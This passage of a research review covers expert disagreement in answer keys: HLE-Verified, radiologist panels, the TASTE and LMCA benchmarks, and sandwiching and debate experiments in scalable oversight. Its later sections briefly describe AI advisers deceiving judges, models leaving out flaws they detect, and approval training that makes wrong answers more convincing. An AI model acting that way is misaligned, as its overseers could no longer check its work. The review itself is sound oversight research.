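The gap between 18% and 29% comes partly from different rules for settling disagreements among experts. Phan and colleagues calculated that their 18% would become 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. Both sides also had an interest in the result, since one had made the exam and the other had been testing its own agent on it.

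In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Experts checked each question, answer and worked solution, and AI models attempted each question eight times as a further check. If an item seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and other experts chose between them or combined them.

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept without changes | 668 | 27% |
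| Revised and checked again | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Some questions were revised because they lacked a necessary assumption or contained faulty notation, not because their answers were wrong. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose question or answer had been wrong. Many of the models' apparent failures on those items were due to errors in the exam. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the experts used the models' own attempts to help decide which items were faulty.

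Zhai and colleagues kept the 689 uncertain questions in a separate set and recorded why each was uncertain and what kind of specialist might resolve it. Some were ambiguous because answering them would require assumptions that the question doesn't state. Others required knowledge that the reviewers lacked, or had left experts divided. The count of 689 isn't an estimate of how many questions are unanswerable, because the researchers revised questions only in mathematics, the sciences and computer science. Out of caution, they put doubtful questions from subjects with more subjective conventions in the uncertain set.

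### What changes when specialists talk

Doctors have long relied on discussion among specialists when there is no definitive test. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, studied how well this works. They collected 1,100 chest X-rays from hospitals in India and had two separate panels of three radiologists examine each one. The radiologists first worked alone, looking for six kinds of abnormality. If a panel disagreed, its members discussed the X-ray anonymously online, giving their labels and comments in turn.

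The panels resolved 88% of their disagreements within two rounds. The researchers settled the other 12% by majority vote, although one panel first had up to three more rounds.

The second panel shows whether a consensus is reproducible. If discussion brings each panel closer to the truth, the two panels should also agree more with each other. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, first between two individual radiologists and then between the panels.

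| Finding | Individuals | Panels, before discussion | Panels, after discussion | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 | Somebody missed it |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 | Where to draw the line |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 | Where to draw the line |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 | What kind of abnormality it is |
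| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 | Only the clearest cases won a majority |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 | All of the first three |

Discussion clearly improved agreement between the panels on fractures and fluid, but made little difference to the other findings and slightly reduced agreement on nodules. So although each panel settled most of its disagreements, much of the consensus it reached was specific to that panel. In one case of a suspected collapsed lung, the two panels reached opposite conclusions after discussing the same image. A researcher with only one panel would have recorded that panel's conclusion as the correct answer.

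The fractures are the best evidence of weak judges. Often only one radiologist had noticed a subtle break, and the others accepted it once they knew where to look. Deference to the majority can't explain this, because the majority changed its mind. The panels agreed just as well (0.75) without discussion when the researchers counted every fracture that at least one of the three radiologists had marked. For missed fractures, then, another radiologist helps more than a debate. In one dispute over an enlarged heart, a lone dissenter also persuaded the others, by measuring the heart's width relative to the chest.

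Disputes about the threshold for a finding were more persistent. Two radiologists can see the same faint markings and disagree about whether to call them normal or mild fluid. Duggan and colleagues recommend agreeing on definitions beforehand, which would give ambiguous items a clear answer. Definitions help less when the image lacks the necessary information. For example, an infection and a tumour can look identical on a chest X-ray, so the radiologists may need another kind of scan.

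Without a second panel, a fall in disagreement is hard to interpret. *Expert consensus on the identification, diagnosis, and treatment of neurotrophic keratopathy* reports on a panel that rated 735 scenarios involving an eye disease, including whether to test the cornea's sensitivity. The experts disagreed on 40% of the scenarios before they met and on 6% after discussing them. These percentages don't show whether the experts learned from one another or whether some deferred to more senior or more insistent colleagues.

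A senior specialist who settles disputes alone creates a similar uncertainty, because the answer key then contains the specialist's misconceptions as well as knowledge. The procedure can also remove the hardest items. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, two annotators answered questions about cancer patients' records, and a senior haematologist ruled on most of the cases where they disagreed. The haematologist also sorted the disagreements into types, one of which was for answers that differed only in wording. But the researchers excluded a question if both annotators abstained, or if the haematologist did. This is sensible when building an answer key, but it means that accuracy on the remaining questions doesn't measure performance on those that nobody could answer.

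Disagreement that survives discussion doesn't prove that an item has no answer either. R1 and R2, the safety researchers who agreed to disagree about jailbreak proposals, had no results from the projects to consult. Duggan and colleagues likewise had no CT scans to compare with the X-rays the radiologists read, so nobody knows how many of the unresolved 12% a better image would have settled.

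## Expert disagreement over research proposals and conceptual arguments

Most research plans and philosophical arguments have no equivalent of the better scan that can sometimes settle a dispute between radiologists, so anyone testing how well AI models judge them has to build the answer key from expert opinion. Two recent projects do this in different ways. TASTE covers plans for AI safety research and keeps only the comparisons on which expert opinion seems most dependable. LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) covers subjects such as ethics and decision theory, and asks experts how good an argument is instead of whether its conclusion is true.

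### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and UK AISI had written for a four-month fellowship. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals in response to the questions. Baig's team added some questions of their own and discarded others, which left 45 questions with three AI-written proposals each.

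Ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience served as raters, with four assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, 3 meant something a research trainee might pitch over lunch, and 5 meant the work of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their answers.

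Each question therefore had two pairs of raters, and the pairs never discussed it with each other, like the two panels of radiologists who read the same X-rays. Baig and colleagues took one rater's preference between two proposals and counted how often the raters in the other pair shared it. Agreement by chance would be 50%. The table gives the results for proposals that answered the same question, excluding ties, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

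| Rater's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All labels | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

Baig and colleagues report that discussion raised agreement from 53% to 68%, but the first figure covers all labels and the second covers only strong-confidence labels. Strong-confidence labels already had 59% agreement before discussion, so confidence accounts for six of the fifteen points. The other nine could be chance, because with so few comparisons a difference of that size is only about one standard error. Across all labels, discussion didn't raise agreement.

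Discussion may still have helped the raters recognise which of their opinions were well founded. They restated their confidence afterwards, so the set of scores labelled strong-confidence changed. Baig and colleagues also averaged each strong-confidence score from before the discussion with the partner's score, which should cancel some random errors without any conversation. Agreement between the averaged scores was 57% (44 comparisons), so the conversations may have added something that averaging could not.

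However, 30 of the 58 comparisons behind the 68% figure came from R1, the researcher who had preferred the simplest jailbreak proposal. Other raters agreed with 62% of her strong preferences after discussion, hardly more than the 59% for all her preferences before it. In the 28 comparisons from the other six researchers who gave strong labels, raters agreed 21 times (75%). Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from those 28 comparisons.

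### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions. They had Anthropic's Fable 5 model summarise the disagreements, draw up a list of causes and assign one main cause to each of 129 disagreements. The last column of the table shows where each cause fits best in this report's terms.

| Main cause | Share | Most natural classification |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Weak judge |
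| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Weak judge |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Ambiguous item |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Ambiguous item |
| They had different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% | Out-of-reach item |
| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% | Item that depends on differing values |
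| Other | 19% | Unclassified |

On this reading, weak judges account for 26% of the disagreements, so better judges alone would have left most of them unresolved. But several of the classifications are debatable.

The cause is least clear for the largest group of disagreements. Two researchers who expect different results from an experiment may both be making reasonable guesses about something nobody can know yet, or one of them may work in that area and have seen similar experiments fail. Baig and colleagues recommend that future raters judge only proposals within their narrower specialisms. That would reduce these disagreements only if weak judges cause some of them.

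Disputes about how well a proposal answered its question could also be the raters' fault. The raters had instructions to assume that all the proposals answered the questions well enough and to concentrate on the ideas. A rater who marked a proposal down for missing the question may have forgotten this.

Some differences in weighting may come from different forecasts rather than different values. A project's importance depends partly on which dangers future AI systems will pose, and two people with the same values can disagree about that. Some of the 21% may therefore belong with the out-of-reach items.

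If every dispute about expectations or about answering the question came from a weak judge, weak judges would account for 54% of the disagreements instead of 26%. Nearly half would still have another cause or none that Fable 5 could classify.

Assigning a single cause also hides mixtures of causes, like the one in the jailbreak dispute. The discussions could reveal only causes that made the researchers disagree, so a misconception shared by all ten would have given them no disagreement to discuss.

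### Turning the ratings into an answer key

To build the test, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals if, after discussion, one rater had strong confidence in both scores and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They used that rater's preference as the correct answer. Among strong-confidence labels for the same question, requiring the two-point gap raised agreement from 68% to 83%, though on only 18 comparisons. Before discussion, labels that met both conditions matched other raters' preferences 46% of the time (26 comparisons), so a strong, confident preference at that stage did not predict what other raters thought.

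Baig and colleagues also paired proposals that answered different questions, which gave them many more pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of the resulting 166, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, leaving 92 pairs.

Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would get 77% of these pairs right. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so for pairs from different questions they drew a score for each proposal from raters who hadn't discussed it with the person who set the answer. They then checked whether the "correct" proposal had the higher score, leaving out ties. They think the estimate is slightly too low because different people might score the two proposals, and one person's 3 may be another's 4. When they used only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but this covered just 50 of the 92 pairs.

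There are also reasons to think that 77% is too high. Without the four proposals that appear most often, the estimate falls to about 70%. The researchers also set the rules for confidence and score gaps after seeing that both factors raised agreement, then measured agreement on the same ratings. New raters would probably agree somewhat less.

The answer key also depends heavily on a few people. R1 set 38 of the 92 answers, and four of the ten researchers set none. On 16 pairs, most comparisons with other raters went against the key, so a model that agreed with those raters would lose points.

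### Models that score close to chance

Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models by asking them to predict which of two proposals a particular researcher had scored higher. Fable 5 did best, with 60%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst, with 41%. On 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten points either way. If all 19 models had guessed at random, the best would typically have scored about 60%.

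Fable 5 probably wasn't just guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as the researchers increased its reasoning effort. It improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both settings.

Some of the failures are clearly due to the models rather than the task. The quality of a proposal can't depend on whether a judge reads it first or second, but reversing the order changed the least stable model's stated probabilities by about 25 percentage points on average. The models also gave too much weight to the questions. On the 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question, Fable 5 scored 31% when it could see the question and 47% when it couldn't. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points, although all five had received the raters' instructions to concentrate on the ideas.

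Other differences are harder to call mistakes. Baig and colleagues separately asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. The researchers' preferences correlated fairly well with the models' novelty ratings (0.36 to 0.51), while the models' preferences hardly followed those ratings and instead followed their importance ratings. So the models could often tell which idea was newer but gave this less weight than the researchers did. This made them worse at their task, which was to predict the researchers' preferences, but it doesn't clearly show that they failed to recognise good research, because the researchers themselves disagreed about how much novelty should count. By contrast, Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, scored models by the results of experiments the models designed, and the best model outperformed human experts.

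Among the 19 models, newer ones didn't reliably do better than older ones. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%, while OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, each scored 48%. Seven models scored below 50%, but this could be bad luck, because with only 92 pairs a score would have to be below about 40% to rule that out, and none was. A model that consistently scored below 50% would be responding to some difference between the proposals but picking the ones the researchers liked less.

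Critics of *TASTE* have questioned whether the test was fair to either the researchers or the models. The researchers had 150 minutes to rate and discuss fifteen proposals, or ten minutes each. The models had no web search and nobody to talk to, although the researchers agreed better than chance only after discussion. The *TASTE* team accepted the point about discussion and conceded that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. But they argued that a capable model should benefit more from extra reasoning than from a script that imitates a conversation. That argument is reasonable for Fable 5, which did better with more reasoning, but less so for the models that didn't.

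Raters were also short of time in a side experiment that compared AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones. Each kind won about half the time, but the raters also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the even split may reflect an inability to tell good proposals from bad rather than equal quality. The raters had no discussion stage and didn't state their confidence, and Baig and colleagues concluded that they would have needed more time and a discussion.

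### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question *conceptual* if nobody has the correct answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by arguing. One example is whether people have free will. Their project relies on people agreeing more easily about the quality of an argument than about its conclusion.

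Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Bob objects that the theory has problems if the amount of well-being is infinite. Supporters and opponents of utilitarianism can agree that this objection is sound, that it isn't the most central one, and that it has little bearing on Alice's argument if she was discussing only finite cases.

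The dataset now contains 560 short position texts and 1,461 critiques of them, according to Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

- *Centrality* is how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- *Strength* is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- *Correctness* is how much of what the critique says is true.
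- *Clarity* is how precisely a careful reader can work out what it means.
- *Dead weight* is how much of it contributes nothing to the argument.
- *Single issue* is whether it sticks to one objection.
- *Overall* is its quality, all things considered.

The product of centrality and strength measures how much damage a critique does. Suppose a position is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z. Z then has a 75% chance. If X were false, that would fall to 50%, a loss of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only halves the reader's confidence in X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6, which matches the proportional fall in the chance of Z from 75% to 62.5%.

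Raters often couldn't say whether a critique was a strong attack on a minor claim or a weak attack on a central one, because the answer depended on which claim they thought it was attacking. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare only the product of centrality and strength, and ignore disagreements about either one alone. This handles the ambiguity well because nobody has to decide which reading is correct.

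One position in the dataset concerns whether a moral conclusion can follow from purely factual premises. Its argument is: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports a belief. Another critique is that the second premise implies a moral claim, namely that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. That critique scored 0.95, 1 and 1.

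Claude Opus 4, a leading model in 2025, gave the first critique 0.9. The raters agreed almost perfectly and had a simple reason, which suggests that Opus 4 was a weak judge here.

Raters agreed less about a critique of the view that only interference by others, and not poverty, can make people less free. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. It relies on an intuition, and people's intuitions about such cases often depend on whether they accept the conclusion, so rating the argument doesn't entirely avoid the original dispute.

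### Seven or eight hours of discussion

Cooper and colleagues tested their raters on 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some. The raters then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours in two meetings, and further in writing. They were supposed to change a rating only because of a point about the argument, not because others disagreed. On a weighted average of the scales, individual raters' answers differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 after it.

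Most of the large disagreements had arisen because raters read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a critique. Only three remained large. In one, the raters still found each other's readings implausible, and another was the dispute about freedom. The third concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live, and the raters disagreed about how far the position had already allowed for this. Their overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

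The raters agreed closely about the strength of another critique, although they held opposite views about its conclusion. This is what Cooper and colleagues had hoped to find. But only one group took part, so the test can't show whether other philosophers would have given the same ratings. The radiologists' panels also settled most of their disagreements, often without their views moving closer together.

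Emery Cooper, the main rater, rechecked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's. Their average distance from the group's eventual answer fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Part of this drop is automatic, because her final ratings count towards the group's answer, but it also suggests that much of her initial error came from slips that rechecking could fix. She could compare her ratings with those of AI judges, but felt that this helped little.

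According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible judge would score about 85. LMCA makes up 60% of their Conceptual Reasoning Index. A test of whether models' beliefs and preferences are consistent and a test of decision theory make up 20% each, and a perfect model could score about 100 on both. The highest possible index score is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91.

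As of August 10, 2026, Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6 (margin of error 2.1). Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to approach the LMCA ceiling within about a year. But Opus 5 scored 51% on *TASTE*, no better than chance. It may be better at judging arguments than research plans. However, *TASTE* is also much smaller, and its answer key depends more on tastes that differed among the researchers.

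LMCA relies even more heavily on one person, Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. More than half have no other rating. If she has a blind spot, a model can raise its score by learning it. A model might also score well by recognising who wrote a critique. Cooper and colleagues warn that, in the 2025 version of the dataset, the long critiques they wrote themselves were almost always strong, while those written by AI models were disproportionately weak.

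### What selection leaves out

In *TASTE*, four raters each compared three pairs of proposals for each of 45 questions, giving up to 540 preferences between proposals that answered the same question. Only 19 met the conditions for confidence and score gap. Being selective makes sense, because an answer key no better than chance can't distinguish a good judge from a bad one. But the result measures performance only on comparisons where an expert had a firm opinion that others often shared. A developer who used a model to choose between new proposals would mostly face the kind of comparison that Baig and colleagues left out.

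Some of those comparisons may be indeterminate because they depend on values or on experiments that nobody has run. But others may have dropped out because the raters didn't know the field well enough to feel confident, and a specialist might have found them easy. Baig and colleagues also collected ratings for another 24 questions but considered those ratings lower in quality because agreement was much lower. They may be right, but agreement would also be low if those proposals were harder to judge.

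Selection can also preserve shared mistakes. All ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre. If people there tend to favour certain kinds of project without good reason, they will judge those projects confidently and agree with one another, and their shared bias will end up in the answer key as correct answers.

Cooper and colleagues can include contested subjects, but a judge could rate every critique of utilitarianism perfectly and still not know whether utilitarianism is true. They assume that judging arguments well helps people reach better conclusions, and they support this by pointing out that people normally use arguments to reach conclusions in philosophy. This assumption is plausible, but nobody can test it directly without knowing which conclusions are correct.

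Specialists could re-examine a sample of the research proposal comparisons that Baig and colleagues left out, spending a week on the sample instead of ten minutes per proposal. If separate groups of specialists then reached the same verdicts for reasons the first raters had missed, the first raters were probably weak judges. If the specialists still disagreed, running a few of the projects would settle some disputes about what the experiments would find, but not disputes about how much novelty should count.

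## Sandwiching experiments with human judges

Nobody knew which of the *TASTE* proposals would have worked, so Baig and colleagues couldn't tell how many of their researchers' disagreements came from mistakes. In a sandwiching experiment, somebody knows the answer but the judge doesn't, so if the judge gets an item wrong, it can't be because nobody could have answered it correctly.

### The design

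The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, worked out the details and ran a first trial. The name comes from the model's position between two groups of people:

- The *non-experts* understand the task and do their best, but lack some knowledge or skill that they would need to do it or to check the model's work.
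- The *model* has most of that knowledge or skill but doesn't reliably use it as people want.
- The *experts* can judge the work reliably. They take no part until the end, when they score the result.

For example, a group with no medical training might try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. The model was trained on more medical research than any clinician could read, along with a great deal that is outdated or wrong. The group might accept only advice that stays the same however they phrase the question. Clinicians would then check the advice.

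Bowman and colleagues describe two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting their approach until they are convinced that the model does the task well. The experts then check this judgment by comparing the model with one they supervised themselves. In the outer loop, researchers repeat this with different oversight methods to learn whether any works, how often it fails and how harmful its failures would be. The aim is a method dependable enough that non-experts could succeed in a single pass through the inner loop, with no experts to correct them.

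Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design for their own trial. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question to help them learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The researchers acknowledge that this feedback removes a major difficulty of real oversight, where judges must decide for themselves whether a method is reliable.

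### People and a chatbot in 2022

The trial used two sets of four-option questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU contains exam questions, many of which require specialised knowledge. QuALITY tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages. The model was an early Anthropic chat assistant that is now long out of date.

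| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, but participants were sometimes confidently wrong. When the four-person vote had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

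These figures leave out one participant from each group of five because both did too well without help. One scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, both better than the model. Bowman and colleagues couldn't rule out cheating, but thought that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. If so, a person could answer most of the questions even under the experiment's conditions, and the other participants scored low because they were weak judges.

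The participants who used the model may not have been overseeing it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest that, on MMLU, people may have answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

A rough calculation suggests this rule could account for the whole gain from using the model. Suppose a participant knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest, getting a quarter of those right. She scores 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 57%, the same as the real participants did alone. If she instead asks the model whenever she would have guessed, and it is right 57% of the time, she scores 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 75%. This matches the real participants' score with the model, without her evaluating any of its answers. The rule stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question she can.

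Recchia and colleagues also found that people were less likely to answer an MMLU question correctly if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. That fits their explanation, but people may also have had longer conversations about harder questions.

On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, five points below the real result. Participants there were able to check what the model told them by asking it for quotations and searching the story for names and terms it mentioned. They found the model less useful when a question was open to interpretation, because it was more likely to make things up.

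### Debates about a hidden story

Two later experiments used QuALITY to test debate between two advisers. The judges saw a question, two possible answers and the advisers' arguments, but could not read the story. The advisers had the whole story and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine.

Most of the advisers in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) were students from New York University's debate team. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI models as advisers. Both papers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often human judges chose the right answer.

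| | Human advisers (Michael and colleagues) | GPT-4 advisers (Michael and colleagues) | AI advisers (Khan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 84% | 78% | 88% |
| Single adviser | 74% | 80% | 78% |
| No adviser | Not tested | Not tested | 60% |

Michael and colleagues didn't test judges without an adviser, but in 91% of debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. So the judges knew almost nothing at the start, and debate brought them most of the way to the 92.5% that the researchers considered the highest achievable score, though they saw only 3.5% of the story on average. Dishonest human advisers with no opponent deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, which helps explain why debate gave no advantage with GPT-4.

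Michael and colleagues also studied why judges chose the wrong answer in the roughly two dozen debates between people that ended that way. A debate could have more than one cause of error. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. In 46%, the honest debater did not give the judge important evidence. In 13%, the question was flawed because it rested on a false assumption or the answer key was plainly wrong. In a few others, the question depended on a slight difference in meaning or on guesses that went well beyond the text.

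Even ambiguous questions had a correct answer in the experiment, because the judge's job was to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked. The debaters could therefore argue about what the writer probably had in mind. Michael and colleagues point out that this would not work for an AI system that answers real users. The system would have to find out what the user meant, and a debater might manipulate the user into accepting a misleading version of the question.

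Consultancy is also an easy method to beat. The adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, an AI model that could read the stories answered 92.5% of a similar set of questions correctly. People who accepted such a model's answers would probably have done slightly better than the judges who heard debates. This doesn't make debate useless, because it is meant for models that can't be trusted to answer honestly. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method had helped human judges more than advice from a leading model that chose which answer to defend.

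### When the judge gets too little help

In both debate experiments, many errors arose because the honest side argued badly. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had studied a related problem in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They distinguished a model's ability to *generate* an answer, to *discriminate* between good and bad answers, and to *critique* an answer by describing its flaws in words a person can check.

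A model that discriminates better than it generates can recognise flaws in its own work that it failed to avoid. A model that discriminates better than it critiques can recognise flaws that it doesn't explain. For example, it might reliably give low scores to summaries that get a date wrong but, when asked for criticism, write only that the summary could be more detailed. A person who relies on that criticism will accept the wrong date, although she would have rejected it if the model had pointed it out.

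Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries, and the criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Larger models gave more useful criticism, but the measurements suggested that they also had information about some flaws that they left out. So a judge's failure with an AI assistant isn't enough to show that the item can't be verified, because the assistant may already have the information she needs, and better training or questioning might elicit it.

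A model can also learn to make judging harder. Wen and colleagues found that training a model to win approval can lead people to accept more of its wrong answers, even when the tasks and time limits stay the same. Bowman and colleagues tested people against a model that didn't change, and their results might have been worse if the model had been learning from the participants' verdicts.

Khan and colleagues found a similar effect with an AI judge. The judge became less accurate when they selected a single adviser's arguments for persuasiveness, but more accurate when they did so for both sides of a debate. An opponent may therefore reduce the harm from selecting arguments this way.

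### Confirmation bias

The judges in the story debates had no reason to favour either answer, but a person checking the work of a highly capable AI model usually expects it to be right. Recchia and colleagues tested the effect of this expectation.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first estimate, saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

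After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even in a second group, who earned a bonus of $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took any evidence for one of GPT-4's claims as support for its conclusion. For example, someone might confirm that GPT-4 had translated four Lojban words correctly and become more confident in the whole translation, although GPT-4 had mistranslated the fifth.

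Half the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Overall, participants were about as accurate with the list (73%) as without it (74%). Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to be useful.

Another ten people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. The 106 scored close to GPT-4's own 75%, as they would if most of them had followed it. Ten people are too few to show that GPT-4's answers held good researchers back. But the two highest scores suggest that a non-expert could answer most of these questions with a web search, so weak judging probably caused many of the other participants' errors.

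The participants committed to an estimate before they saw GPT-4's answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a similar step stopped an AI judge from accepting wrong mathematics answers, but that judge could do the mathematics. These participants' first estimates were barely better than chance, which left them little basis for rejecting a wrong answer from GPT-4.

In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people chatted with an older OpenAI model about similar questions. Overall, people with the model's help were right 71% of the time, less often than the model itself (75%). A smaller change, having some of them first read an argument for each of the two answers, made those people more accurate when the model was wrong but not overall.

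The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which people got the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. Judges could not catch a model this way if it was wrong but consistent.

Debate may also help people who start with strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They were 4% to 10% more accurate after hearing two AI advisers argue than after consulting one. People with mainstream views gained the most, up to 15.2% on COVID-19 claims. Sceptics who had started out wrong also moved towards accurate views.

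In the March 2026 version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues say their disappointing results apply only to the simple methods they tested and reveal little about scalable oversight in general. That seems right, given how poor the AI-written research questions were.

### Vague requests and divided expertise

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) extends sandwiching to people who can't say exactly what they want, such as somebody who asks an AI model to build a website. The request is usually vague, and the person may be unable to check the finished code. The paper's system breaks the project into small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options for each. Users can also answer that they don't know or don't care. The system then writes a specification, and the evaluation measures how many of the user's requirements the specification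 includes.

With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, specifications met 55% of the requirements, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation. The researchers emphasise this 54% relative improvement (0.554 / 0.359 = 1.54), which is the most favourable comparison. Gemini's own coding tool met 46% without asking the user anything. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score rose only from 57% after a conversation to 62% with specifications.

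Most of the "users" were AI models playing non-experts, and another AI model did the scoring. Each simulated user started with a full list of requirements, which the researchers had created from a real website. A vague request was therefore ambiguous only to the system, and enough questions could always resolve it. Real users may not have decided what they want, and the way a system asks could influence what they decide.

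Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, address questions that no single expert can answer. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be certain that it isn't heart disease. Their method picks one of the K possible answers at random and asks a specialist in that field whether it is correct. Usually it isn't, and the specialist only rules it out. If q is the share of these cases in which an AI model avoided the answer that the specialist ruled out, the model's accuracy A is approximately:

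A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose there are four possible answers and the model is right 70% of the time. When it is wrong, there is a one in three chance that it picked the answer the specialist ruled out, so this happens in 10% of all cases. That makes q 0.9, and the formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. This estimate is less precise than one based on full answers, and in this example researchers would need about 386 partial answers to match the precision of 100 full ones.

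Yin and colleagues tested the formula by generating the specialists' replies from existing answer keys, so they haven't shown that real specialists would rule out answers reliably. If real specialists can do this, the group can answer these questions, because asking every specialist would reveal the answer. The method makes checking such questions less work. Yin and colleagues recognise that it doesn't work when the boundary of the correct answer is unclear or when nobody can turn an open-ended question into a list of options.

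### What sandwiching leaves out

Researchers can run a sandwiching experiment only if somebody can score the result. This excludes items that nobody can get right and, as far as the experts or the answer key can identify them, items with no single correct answer. A better informed or more skilled judge would have succeeded on the remaining items. Sandwiching therefore can't measure how often weak judges cause oversight to fail in general, because researchers choose tasks on which weak judges must be the cause of any failure.

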